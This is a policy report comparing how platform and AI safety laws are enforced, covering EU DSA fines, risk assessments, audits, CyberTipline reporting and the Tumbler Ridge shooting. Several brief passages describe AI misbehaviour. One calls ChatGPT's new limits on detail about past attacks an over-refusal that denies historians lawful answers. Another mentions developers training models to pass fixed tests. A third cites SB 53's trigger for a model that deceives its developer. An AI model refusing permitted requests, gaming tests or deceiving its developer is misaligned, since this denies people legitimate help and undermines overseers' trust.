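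Operators of nudification tools resemble the companies that owe Ofcom fines. They are often small, can incorporate anywhere, and can reopen under another name within days. But regulators can also act against the companies these operators depend on, including app stores, payment processors, advertising networks and software hosts. These intermediaries have assets and reputations to protect, so pressure on a dozen of them may achieve more than a hundred fines on tool operators. Authorities can enforce Europe's ban on nudification tools partly this way, because product safety law also lets them act against sellers and distributors.

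The developer of an open-weight model may be easy to find but unable to fix copies already released. A withdrawal order leaves those copies running, and business disruption measures have no service to cut off. A regulator therefore has the most influence before release, when it can still ask for tests and changes. The AI Act gives the AI Office a role at that stage only if the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk or the developer chooses to cooperate.

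### Enforcement of AI rules so far

Enforcement of the AI misuse rules has hardly begun. The nudification ban took effect three days ago. The AI Office has been able to fine model developers only since August, and no such fine had become public by early December.

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this, and no penalty had become public by December. One advantage of making companies publish their frameworks is that outsiders can compare a promise with a release, as the Midas Project did. But California may rely heavily on such volunteers to find violations.

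Federal prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Take It Down Act against individuals, including an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in 2026. Ofcom has probably come closest to enforcing a rule against an AI tool's operator, using a platform law. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site, £50,000 for lacking age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer a request. Hoddinott and Storey found that Ofcom had recovered the same total, £55,000. Ofcom does not identify who has paid, but if it was Itai Tech, Ofcom collected from one nudification company more easily than from most of the pornography sites.

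The pace of DSA cases is the best guide to when the AI Act's duties on model developers will be enforced, because the Commission enforces both laws through similar procedures. If the AI Office opened a case on its first possible day and took as long as the three DSA cases that ended in fines, it would reach a decision between about March and December 2028. Confidence in this range is moderate. The AI Office has fewer experienced staff than the DSA team had, which could delay a decision, but it also has far fewer companies to watch, and several of them signed its code of practice. Developers could make commitments within months of a case opening. The first fine will probably be well below the maximum, since the Commission has already reduced one fine because the law was new.

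The platform record suggests that companies will pay any fines they receive under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It is a much weaker guide to whether the authorities will discover violations, because users could see most platform failures but can't see whether a developer has tested its model. New York's new office is better equipped to discover violations than California's attorney general because it receives fees from developers and can write rules.

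Ofcom's experience is the closest guide to how the nudification ban will work and how the Take It Down Act will affect foreign sites. Large services will mostly comply, some smaller ones will block the EU, and the operators of a number of dedicated tools will ignore every letter from regulators. This forecast deserves fairly high confidence because the same kinds of operator have already behaved this way in Britain. The FTC has less power than Ofcom over foreign sites because American law gives it no general power to have a website blocked. If it announces many penalties against foreign sites, the useful figures will be how much it has collected and how many of the sites still show the images.

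## Whether mandatory risk assessments and public reports changed company conduct

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has changed what large platforms write about their risks more clearly than how they handle those risks. The European Commission has fined two marketplaces over inadequate risk assessments and has provisionally found Meta's and TikTok's inadequate. In all four cases it compared the company's report with other evidence, such as test purchases, internal data or complaints. Laws on powerful AI models rely on similar documents, and most provide for fewer outside checks.

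### The yearly cycle

A very large service must assess its systemic risks in writing once a year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The assessment covers the service's design, its algorithms and the ways people use it. The company's measures against the risks must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, with particular regard for free expression. An outside firm that the company chooses and pays audits its compliance, and the company has a month to set out how it will act on the recommendations. The company sends these documents to the Commission and to the regulator in its European home country, then publishes them without the parts it considers confidential.

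Nobody approves an assessment in advance. The Commission can investigate an assessment it doubts, but until it does, a weak one stands and the company writes another the following year. The audit rules are also ambiguous in several respects, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025).

The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and the best ways to reduce them. Its second overview (2026) draws on reports from 23 platforms and two search engines. The Board declined to call any measure a good practice and warned companies not to treat the overview as guidance. The overview mostly lists what "some providers" had mentioned. For example, some had raised the minimum age for livestreaming from 13 to 16, but the Board did not name them or measure the effect.

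Companies also had no official method to follow. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) collected reports from eight large platforms and found that each reported risk in its own way, except Facebook and Instagram, which both belong to Meta. A risk that one company rates "medium" might be "high" at another, so outsiders cannot use the ratings to rank the companies.

### What the Commission found

Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission hired an independent organisation to buy products on the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Temu also did not properly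 examine how its recommendations and its payments to influencers could spread illegal products.

The testers' purchases show that Temu could have checked its own estimate by buying a sample of its products. Because the testers bought from selected categories, their results do not measure what share of all goods on Temu is illegal. In its 2025 report, which the Board quotes, Temu attributed part of the risk to foreign traders who may not know EU law.

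AliExpress relied on a single indicator that did not properly measure whether its moderation kept illegal products from appearing or returning, according to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, a Spanish university's summary of the Commission's decision. The company had also overestimated how well its detection system worked and had not realistically compared the number of its human moderators with their workload. In the Commission's tests, AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them, and some stayed online for weeks after the company had detected them.

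Suppose a marketplace's software flags 100,000 doubtful listings a day, and its 150 reviewers can each check 400. Together they check 60,000, so the backlog grows by 40,000 a day and reaches 1.2 million in a month. The company could truthfully report that its reviewers decide 98% of their cases correctly without disclosing the backlog.

AliExpress replied that the fine ignored its "sound risk management framework" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). The decision concerned its assessments for 2023 and 2024, so later ones may be better. The company must report to an independent monitoring trustee on its binding commitments of June 2025 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*).

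TikTok, unlike Temu, had identified much of the risk that the Commission later raised. Its 2025 report discussed "Concentrated Content", runs of similar videos that break no rule individually but may harm people who watch many of them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the company put concentrated content in a broad category with extended use and social comparison, and rated the category as a whole medium-high risk before safeguards and medium after them.

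To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard, software that spaces out similar videos, applies to videos that break no rules. The number of removals therefore does not measure whether a teenager still sees five videos about sadness in a row.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Commission officials tested TikTok's feed themselves and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. On 6 November 2026 they provisionally concluded that the spacing software was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. They did not need access to the exact algorithm. TikTok can still contest the findings. Officials are keeping their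 test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also makes the findings harder for outsiders to check.

TikTok may have had better evidence than its removal figures. Martin describes a Bloomberg report that TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a control group, which did not receive design changes meant to limit repeated harmful content. Withholding a safety feature raises serious ethical questions, but comparing these users with the rest would have measured its effect directly.

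On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that the risk of scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly risk assessment reports on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also provisionally found that Meta had identified the risk but had not properly assessed how severe or likely it was, or what methods scammers used. Those methods include AI-made advertisements in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment.

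Meta may have made some progress even though the risk stayed constant, because scammers also improved their tools in those years. But that does not explain why Meta had not done enough of the fairly ordinary things the Commission wants, such as verifying advertisers, exchanging warnings with banks and training reviewers to recognise scams. Meta also had a commercial reason to avoid strict checks on advertisers, because it earns money from advertising.

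### What auditors and reviewers found

In the first round of audits, in 2024, the accounting firm EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). Auditors have largely limited themselves to checking procedures, as *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) points out. An auditor who checks only procedures can confirm that a company has a process for finding scam advertisements without sampling any advertisements to see whether the process works.

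X received the only critical audit report of that round and then changed auditors. It may have had other reasons, but the DSA allowed it to replace an auditor that had criticized it, which gives auditors who want to keep their clients a reason to be less critical.

Even a critical auditor may not change a company's conduct. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but Pornhub kept its policy.

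Official guidance had a clearer effect, at least on the reports. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them in their reports. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment: access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. These changes suggest that companies assess a subject more closely when a regulator tells them what it expects, but they do not show that children are safer.

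The 2026 reports also cover AI more. Google added the risks that people will use AI when thinking about suicide and that they will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X's first three reports did not assess its chatbot, Grok. X now acknowledges that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discusses images that people make elsewhere, even though the Commission is investigating it over images that Grok made.

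Bekavac and Palmieri also argue that platforms across the industry find risk in their users' behaviour far more readily than in their own design. The German counselling association bff studied the risk assessments of Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, Pornhub and XVideos and concluded that the companies systematically trivialise violence against women. The association campaigns for victims, and it judged the quality of the assessments rather than the amount of abuse.

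Reviews of the 2026 reports are provisional because some companies have not yet published theirs. Scott and Jahangir searched the reports with an AI-assisted tool that matches exact words, so they may have missed passages that use other terms. They warn that the documents do not show whether companies are keeping their users safe.

### What X changed, and what researchers can see

The DSA lets outside researchers study the platforms' data, which should make lenient assessments easier to expose. The rules cover both public data, such as posts that anyone can read, and internal data. Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since 29 October 2025, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Researchers’ access to platforms’ data* (2025). They apply through a national regulator, which sends the platform a formal request. The request must concern a systemic risk, and *The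 Great Data Standoff* (2025) notes that the breadth of that term can make applications difficult.

X was fined €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Under its action plan, X will stop mistakenly excluding eligible researchers, process applications faster and give them access for free. It had been selling similar access to businesses for $5,000 a month. Its terms will also no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape (automatically collect) public posts from its website.

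*DSA tracker #10*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy (2026), lists the repairs X must also make to its public archive of advertisements. A search that took 200 seconds must become as fast as technically possible. Results will appear on the page instead of in separate spreadsheets, and users will be able to search by an advertisement's content and targeting. The archive will also show the full advertisement and the web address it leads to. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* describes similar promises by TikTok.

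These changes in conduct would let a journalist trace a scam advertisement much faster, but so far X has only promised them. The Board considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points.

Bekavac and Palmieri show that a platform can give every researcher access and still leave out much of what it shows users. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, they used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed, then looked for the same posts through the companies' official research tools. Instagram's tool left out accounts with few followers, which excluded 49% of the posts shown to the test accounts. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become inaccessible,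 often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules.

TikTok's tool also provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser. Both companies' tools omitted most signs of the companies' decisions, such as warning labels and flags that reduce a post's reach. Researchers who rely on these tools will therefore see least of the removed and restricted posts, which they most need to study risk. The test accounts covered two companies and two elections, so the shares may differ elsewhere. In its plan, X promises "appropriate volumes" of data without defining them.

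### Evidence for a case, or paperwork until a fine

Supporters of the duty can point to how regulators use the documents. Without a risk assessment, an official who suspects a marketplace must prove that particular products are illegal and that the company should have acted. Under the DSA, the company has to estimate the danger in writing, and a careless estimate is itself a violation. The Commission based its decisions against Temu and AliExpress partly on two reports from each company. It also used TikTok's reports in a case on addictive design, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*.

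*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes a second benefit, which is that audits, publication and data access let outsiders turn a danger to the public into a danger to the company's business. The Board's overview includes risks that companies had not identified, provided that several independent experts confirmed them. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation also inspired a provision in a September 2026 bill that would stop platforms from choosing videos for children solely by how the children engage with earlier ones.

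Sceptics can answer that companies could write almost anything in their assessments for nearly three years before the first fine over one. During that time, Temu filed general information about its industry and Meta reported much the same scam risk year after year. Both examples support a Commission official's warning, after the Temu decision, that platforms should not treat the process "as a simple exercise", as reported in Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026).

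There is strong evidence that mandatory risk assessments and public reports help regulators, but little evidence that writing them leads companies to change their products. The best example of a product change is TikTok's withdrawal in 2024 of a scheme that paid people to watch videos. The European Commission had objected that TikTok launched the scheme without first assessing its risks, so the duty did change a product, but only after officials opened a case.

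Companies that are not under investigation would provide a better test. Researchers could buy the same kinds of charger and toy each year from Temu, AliExpress, Amazon and Zalando. If safety improved at the marketplaces that had not paid a fine, the threat of a fine would be a plausible reason. The Commission's next decision on AliExpress should also help. The company's plan to fix its risk assessment was due on 20 October, and the Commission has until about 20 December to rule on it.

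The Commission fined Temu after the company wrote too little about its own risks, and it accused TikTok of doing too little about a risk that TikTok had described candidly. A cautious company may therefore find it safest to name every risk and rate most of them "medium". Regulators can discourage this only by checking the ratings.

### AI safety frameworks as the parallel duty

The closest thing AI developers have to the DSA assessment is a safety framework, which describes the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. A risk report or model report applies the framework to particular models. California's SB 53 requires both, and companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to producing them too.

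*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* explains that the AI Act defines systemic risk, whereas the DSA only lists examples. The code also names four dangers that every signatory must assess, including biological weapons and harmful manipulation. AI developers who sign therefore have less freedom than platforms to choose which risks to discuss, but they still decide how much of each risk is acceptable.

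| Question | DSA | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the measure? | The company, with Commission guidelines on a few subjects such as minors | The company, for the four dangers the code names | The company |
| Who checks the result? | An auditor the company hires, then the Commission | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, then the AI Office | Nobody has to; the attorney general can sue |
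| Who sees the evidence? | The public sees edited reports; approved researchers can request internal data | The AI Office sees the reports; the public may see summaries | The public sees edited documents; state officials get summaries of risks from in-house use |
| What does lenient grading risk? | A fine of up to 6% of turnover | Under the AI Act, an order to change the model or a fine of up to 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million for a false or misleading statement, unless it was reasonable and in good faith |

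Whether a company reports that its model needs extra safeguards can depend on the measure it chooses. In a hypothetical test, 10% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task without an AI model and 18% complete it with one. A company that requires extra safeguards once a model doubles the success rate would truthfully report that this model is below its threshold, while a company that sets its threshold at a gain of five percentage points would truthfully report that the same model is above it.

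SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because it punishes a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum level of safety. A promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to block 99% of dangerous requests in a specified test. A developer can later weaken a precise promise, but it must publish the change and its reasons, so outsiders at least have a record.

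An outsider can correct a company's own account. In November 2026, for example, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast AI progress was accelerating. Using internal data that Anthropic had let it access for a separate assessment, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days after METR published that estimate, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress, though it cited what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

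Anthropic gave METR, a critical evaluator, access that platforms have seldom granted voluntarily. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central point. The case shows that even a company that publishes detailed reports can assess itself too favourably. It concerns the speed of AI research, not misuse, so it does not show that Anthropic underestimates the risk of biological attacks or cyberattacks.

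### Features most likely to matter

Independent product testing probably matters most. The Commission learned more by buying chargers on Temu and watching TikTok's feed than by reading the companies' reports. The AI Office can run similar tests on models under the AI Act. Sending test requests would also be a good way to enforce the EU's ban on nudification tools. The platform record is a weaker guide to testing whether models help with biological weapons.

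The next step is an official measure, because companies changed their reports within about a year of receiving guidelines on minors. New York can write rules under the RAISE Act and could require every developer to report the same tests in the same form. Using the same tests each year would also show when a risk isn't falling, as it did with Meta. Developers may train their models to pass a fixed test, so the regulator would need to keep some questions secret, as the Commission did with TikTok.

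Audits will help only if the auditor examines the product and the company cannot easily dismiss an auditor who criticises it. Illinois's requirement for third-party audits may achieve little if auditors only confirm that a framework exists. The code of practice calls for outside evaluators but exempts a company that cannot find qualified ones or whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Publication alone is probably the weakest of these features, although it gives journalists, researchers and employees company claims to check against the facts.

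Judging by the platform record, the first reports under the AI Act will probably be uneven and improve after the AI Office issues detailed guidance or opens a case. Confidence in this forecast is moderate because the same institution supervises both laws. Under SB 53, lenient grades will probably stand unless an employee or an outside evaluator challenges them, though the platform record supports this forecast less directly.

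A direct comparison will soon be possible for ChatGPT, because both sets of rules apply to it. If OpenAI rates the same danger, such as help with scams, differently in its DSA assessment and its reports on the underlying models, regulators can ask why.

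## Whether reports to authorities were usable

Reports to authorities concern a particular person or event, unlike risk assessments, which describe what might go wrong on a service. The United States has the longest record of such reports. Its police have used them to rescue children and arrest offenders, but receive far more than they can investigate. Germany also required platforms to report criminal posts, but a court suspended the requirement for two of the largest companies. Most AI laws require reports only about rare, serious incidents, although a school shooting in Canada in February 2026 has led politicians to demand that AI companies warn police about dangerous users.

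### The CyberTipline

American companies send their mandatory reports of child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. NCMEC staff work out where the uploader probably was and pass the report to police there. The CyberTipline has received more than 226 million reports, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The law does not require companies to search for the material, but many automatically compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, which explains much of the volume.

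The yearly total of reports to NCMEC rose from about 29 million in 2021 to 32 million in 2022 and 36.2 million in 2023, then fell to 20.5 million in 2024 and rose slightly to 21.3 million in 2025. The fall does not mean that there was less abuse, because NCMEC had begun to let companies "bundle" many copies of one viral image into a single report, as the campaign group Fight the New Drug notes. The 2024 reports covered about 29 million separate incidents. The totals therefore depend on how companies file reports as well as how much abuse they find.

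NCMEC sorts reports by whether police could act on them (*2025 CyberTipline Report*). A "referral" contains enough information to act on, usually details of the user, the images and a possible location. An "informational" report contains too little, or concerns a widely spread image that companies have already reported many times. In 2025 NCMEC classed 18.8 million reports as referrals and 4.5 million as informational, so about four in five were usable in principle. The share is approximate because the two figures add up to more than the year's total, which suggests NCMEC counted some reports more than once.

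Estimates for the United States put the share of reports that led to an arrest at roughly 5% to 8%. In 2025 NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. More than 10% of the reports from companies lacked enough information to locate the offence, so NCMEC could not send them to a local police force. About 77% of all reports concerned users outside the United States, so their usefulness depended mostly on police in other countries.

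### Why police could not sort the reports

In April 2024, Stanford University researchers published a study of how reports are handled, from platform moderators to detectives. They interviewed 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff and platform employees, according to Newser's *AI-Generated Child Sex Abuse May Swamp Tip Line*. They concluded that the CyberTipline is enormously valuable but that police cannot reliably tell which reports to investigate first, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains.

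One cause was that reports lacked detail. Two reports can look identical to a detective even though one concerns a man abusing a child and the other a teenager who forwarded a shocking meme. The company can often tell the difference, because it can see the user's other messages and whether the image is already circulating as a joke. If it leaves the fields for that information blank, the detective has to investigate both. Some reports were false alarms, which Shelby Grossman, one of the researchers, said "drives law enforcement nuts".

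American constitutional law makes a blank field in a report more harmful. Courts have treated NCMEC as an arm of the government in some cases, so its staff and the police may need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has looked at. The form lets the company state that an employee viewed the file. A company that relies on software and skips this field, which takes seconds to fill in, can delay an investigator by days.

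The volume of material made these problems worse. Companies sent 29.4 million images in 2025. About half of the images and almost three-quarters of the videos were copies of others in the reports. Copies can reveal a new offender, but they can also make it harder to find a new picture of a child whom police could still rescue. NCMEC uses software to recognise files that its staff have already labelled, which leaves analysts more time for new ones.

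Incentives explain much of the poor quality. The law can punish a company for failing to report but not for reporting badly. In the formula used earlier for over-removal, F is the penalty for missing an illegal item and V is the company's loss from a wrong removal. For reporting, V is the company's loss from a wrong report, which is close to zero because the police and the reported user bear the burden. The threshold for reporting is therefore also close to zero, so a cautious company reports nearly everything it suspects.

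### The REPORT Act and the growth of AI reports

The REPORT Act, enacted in May 2024, requires companies to also report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. Companies must keep the evidence for a year instead of 90 days, which gives overloaded police more time to ask for it. The Act also raised the maximum fine for large providers that knowingly fail to report, to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for later ones. It settled a liability question for the cloud companies that serve NCMEC, as the Stanford researchers had recommended, according to AOC Safe Environment's *The CyberTipline*.

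Reports rose quickly in the new categories. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Reports of online enticement reached 1.4 million in 2025, more than two and a half times the 2024 number. NCMEC attributes the increase in trafficking reports to the new duty to report and considers the higher figure more realistic because trafficking was already common. A legal duty can therefore reveal hidden crimes, but the increase alone does not show whether the crimes became more common or whether police solved more of them.

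Reports connected with generative AI have grown faster than any other kind, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI business sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after it found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models, and none of these reports contained information that police could act on. The remaining 330,000 or so were still five times the total for 2024. They include about 182,000 cases in which users had made or possessed AI-generated abuse images, tried to make them, or used AI tools to alter existing ones. In about 133,000 others, 40% of the remaining reports, NCMEC could not tell how AI was used.

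AI companies are among the weakest reporters. NCMEC named 12 companies that each sent at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the location in more than half of them. Four of the 12 were Amazon's AI business, Elon Musk's xAI, the chatbot company Character.AI and the image-tool maker Invoke AI. NCMEC warns companies whose reports consistently contain too little information, and it saw significant improvements from Amazon's AI business, xAI and the dating app Grindr in early 2026. Direct feedback may therefore work within months, and it costs much less than a lawsuit.

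Companies also rarely label AI-generated images. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the files marked only about 11,000. Without a label, a detective may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist. Labelling a real image as AI-generated is worse, because it could lead police to stop looking for a real child.

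### Police reporting in Germany and the EU

NetzDG originally required networks to delete criminal posts but not to tell the police about them. From 1 February 2022, an amendment required networks to send the Federal Criminal Police Office any post they removed that appeared to be a serious crime, such as a death threat or incitement to hatred, along with the user's name and IP address. The police set up a new unit and expected about 250,000 reports a year, leading to some 150,000 investigations. The estimate was plausible, since Twitter alone removed about 116,000 items after complaints in the first half of 2022. At that rate, if half of the removed items were reportable, Twitter would have supplied almost half of the expected annual total.

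Google and Meta challenged the reporting duty, and on 1 March 2022 the Administrative Court of Cologne suspended it for both companies. The court relied on the country-of-origin principle, since both have their European base in Ireland. The companies had also objected to giving police their users' data without a judge's approval. TikTok and Twitter brought similar cases. The duty was supposed to produce a quarter of a million reports a year, but it never applied to some of the networks that would have sent the most, so its record provides little evidence of whether the police could have used the reports.

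The Digital Services Act replaced the German duty with a narrower one. Under Article 18, a host that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens a person's life or safety must promptly inform the police or courts of the country concerned. If the host can't tell which country that is, it may inform Europol, the EU's police agency, or the authorities where it is based. The duty applies to hosts of every size. It does not require them to look for crimes and, according to the Act's preamble, gives them no legal basis for profiling users to find any.

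The public can see very little of what Article 18 has produced. The Act makes companies publish the number of orders they receive from authorities, but not the number of warnings they send. None of the Commission's three fines under the Act concerned Article 18. Companies therefore face little scrutiny over whether they warn police too seldom or too often. Article 18's narrow trigger probably keeps the number of warnings far below what NetzDG would have produced, since most hateful posts do not threaten anyone's life.

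### Why volume swamps a receiver

Software that detects rare events produces many false alarms even when it is very accurate. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, 1,000 of them misuse, and a detector catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would flag 990 harmful requests and 99,990 harmless ones. An official who received all 100,980 flagged requests would find that under 1% were misuse.

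In general, if r is the share of requests that are misuse, s the share of misuse that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of flagged requests that are real is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

When misuse is rare, f matters much more than s. Improving the detector's catch rate from 99% to 100% would add ten real cases to the pile, while reducing false alarms has a large effect:

| False-alarm rate | Requests flagged | Share that are real |
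|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,980 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10,989 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1,990 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1,090 | 91% |

When one in 10,000 requests is misuse, the false-alarm rate must be about that low for half of the flagged requests to be real. Matching uploads against known abuse images can achieve this, because a file's fingerprint either matches a known one or does not. It is much harder to judge whether someone who asks about explosives is a chemistry student, a novelist or a bomber. A newly generated abuse image has no known fingerprint, so detecting it also depends on a classifier's estimate.

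Companies have people review flagged requests to reduce the number they report. If each review takes five minutes, 100,980 flagged requests need about 8,400 hours of work. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless ones. They would send the police 891 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, which the police could probably use. But they would also dismiss 99 real cases that the software had caught. Stricter review makes the reports more reliable but leaves more dangerous people unreported.

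### What AI laws make developers report

AI laws mostly avoid this problem by requiring reports about incidents instead of users. A developer learns of an event, for example from its own monitoring, a customer or the press, and decides whether it meets the legal definition. If it does, the developer must inform the authority by a deadline.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Time limit |
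|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; stolen weights or loss of control over a model, if somebody dies or is injured; a model that deceives its developer outside a test and so increases catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
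| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar events | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | An incident that leads directly or indirectly to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious security breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm |

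Because the definitions differ, California does not require a report if thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, but a company that has signed the EU code must send one within five days. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A Californian report can be short. It must give the date, explain in plain language what happened and why it qualifies, and state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

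Most everyday misuse falls below these thresholds. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages that cheat 200 people out of $3 million, the developer does not have to report it to California, because the losses are far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The EU definition includes serious harm to property, so the same fraud might qualify there if the developer learned of the losses and the model had contributed to them. Neither rule requires the developer to give the police the fraudster's name.

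The EU's phrase "directly or indirectly" could lead to far more reports than the American laws. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and some die by suicide after long conversations with them. If the AI Office treats every such death as a possible serious incident, it could receive a steady flow of reports that need careful medical and technical judgment. If it requires strong evidence that the model contributed, it will receive few reports, and developers will decide most cases themselves. The office's small staff gives it a practical reason to prefer the narrower reading.

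The public cannot yet judge how any of these duties works. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing anonymised summaries in January 2027. New York's duty has not started. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives.

The published figures about AI users come mostly from other channels. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. In the third quarter it referred more than 200 cases to the police, about two a day. It published that figure on 30 October without a breakdown, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out. The law requires OpenAI to make the first kind of report, but the company sets its own threshold for the second.

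### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

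OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's handling of the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, software flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had raised concerns in 2025.

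The detector worked, but the case failed at review. The word "imminent" made a referral unlikely, because the attack was still eight months away. A threshold that requires a named target, a weapon and a date will exclude most people who are still forming a plan, when police or doctors have the most time to intervene. Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria some months before the letter. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to refer an account, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria the company would have referred the account. In March Solomon asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the previous year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).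 In April OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still described the threshold as an "imminent and credible risk", with flexibility about what a user must have said. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier figure, so it is unclear how much the change increased referrals.

The company now also plans to intervene in conversations instead of only reporting them. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user is fixated on violence, and it will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. A historian or a school-safety officer will lose some lawful answers, a clear case of over-refusal that followed public pressure and lawsuits without any new statute.

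Courts may establish a duty before Parliament does. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)). British Columbia's government filed its own suit there the same month. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026)). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026)).

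Canada's federal government introduced a wider bill, the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), on 10 June. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk that their products encourage violence or self-harm and to take emergency measures in a crisis, with offences punishable by fines of up to 5% of global revenue or C$20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). The bill is not yet law. A House of Commons committee had almost finished its hearings by early December and will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

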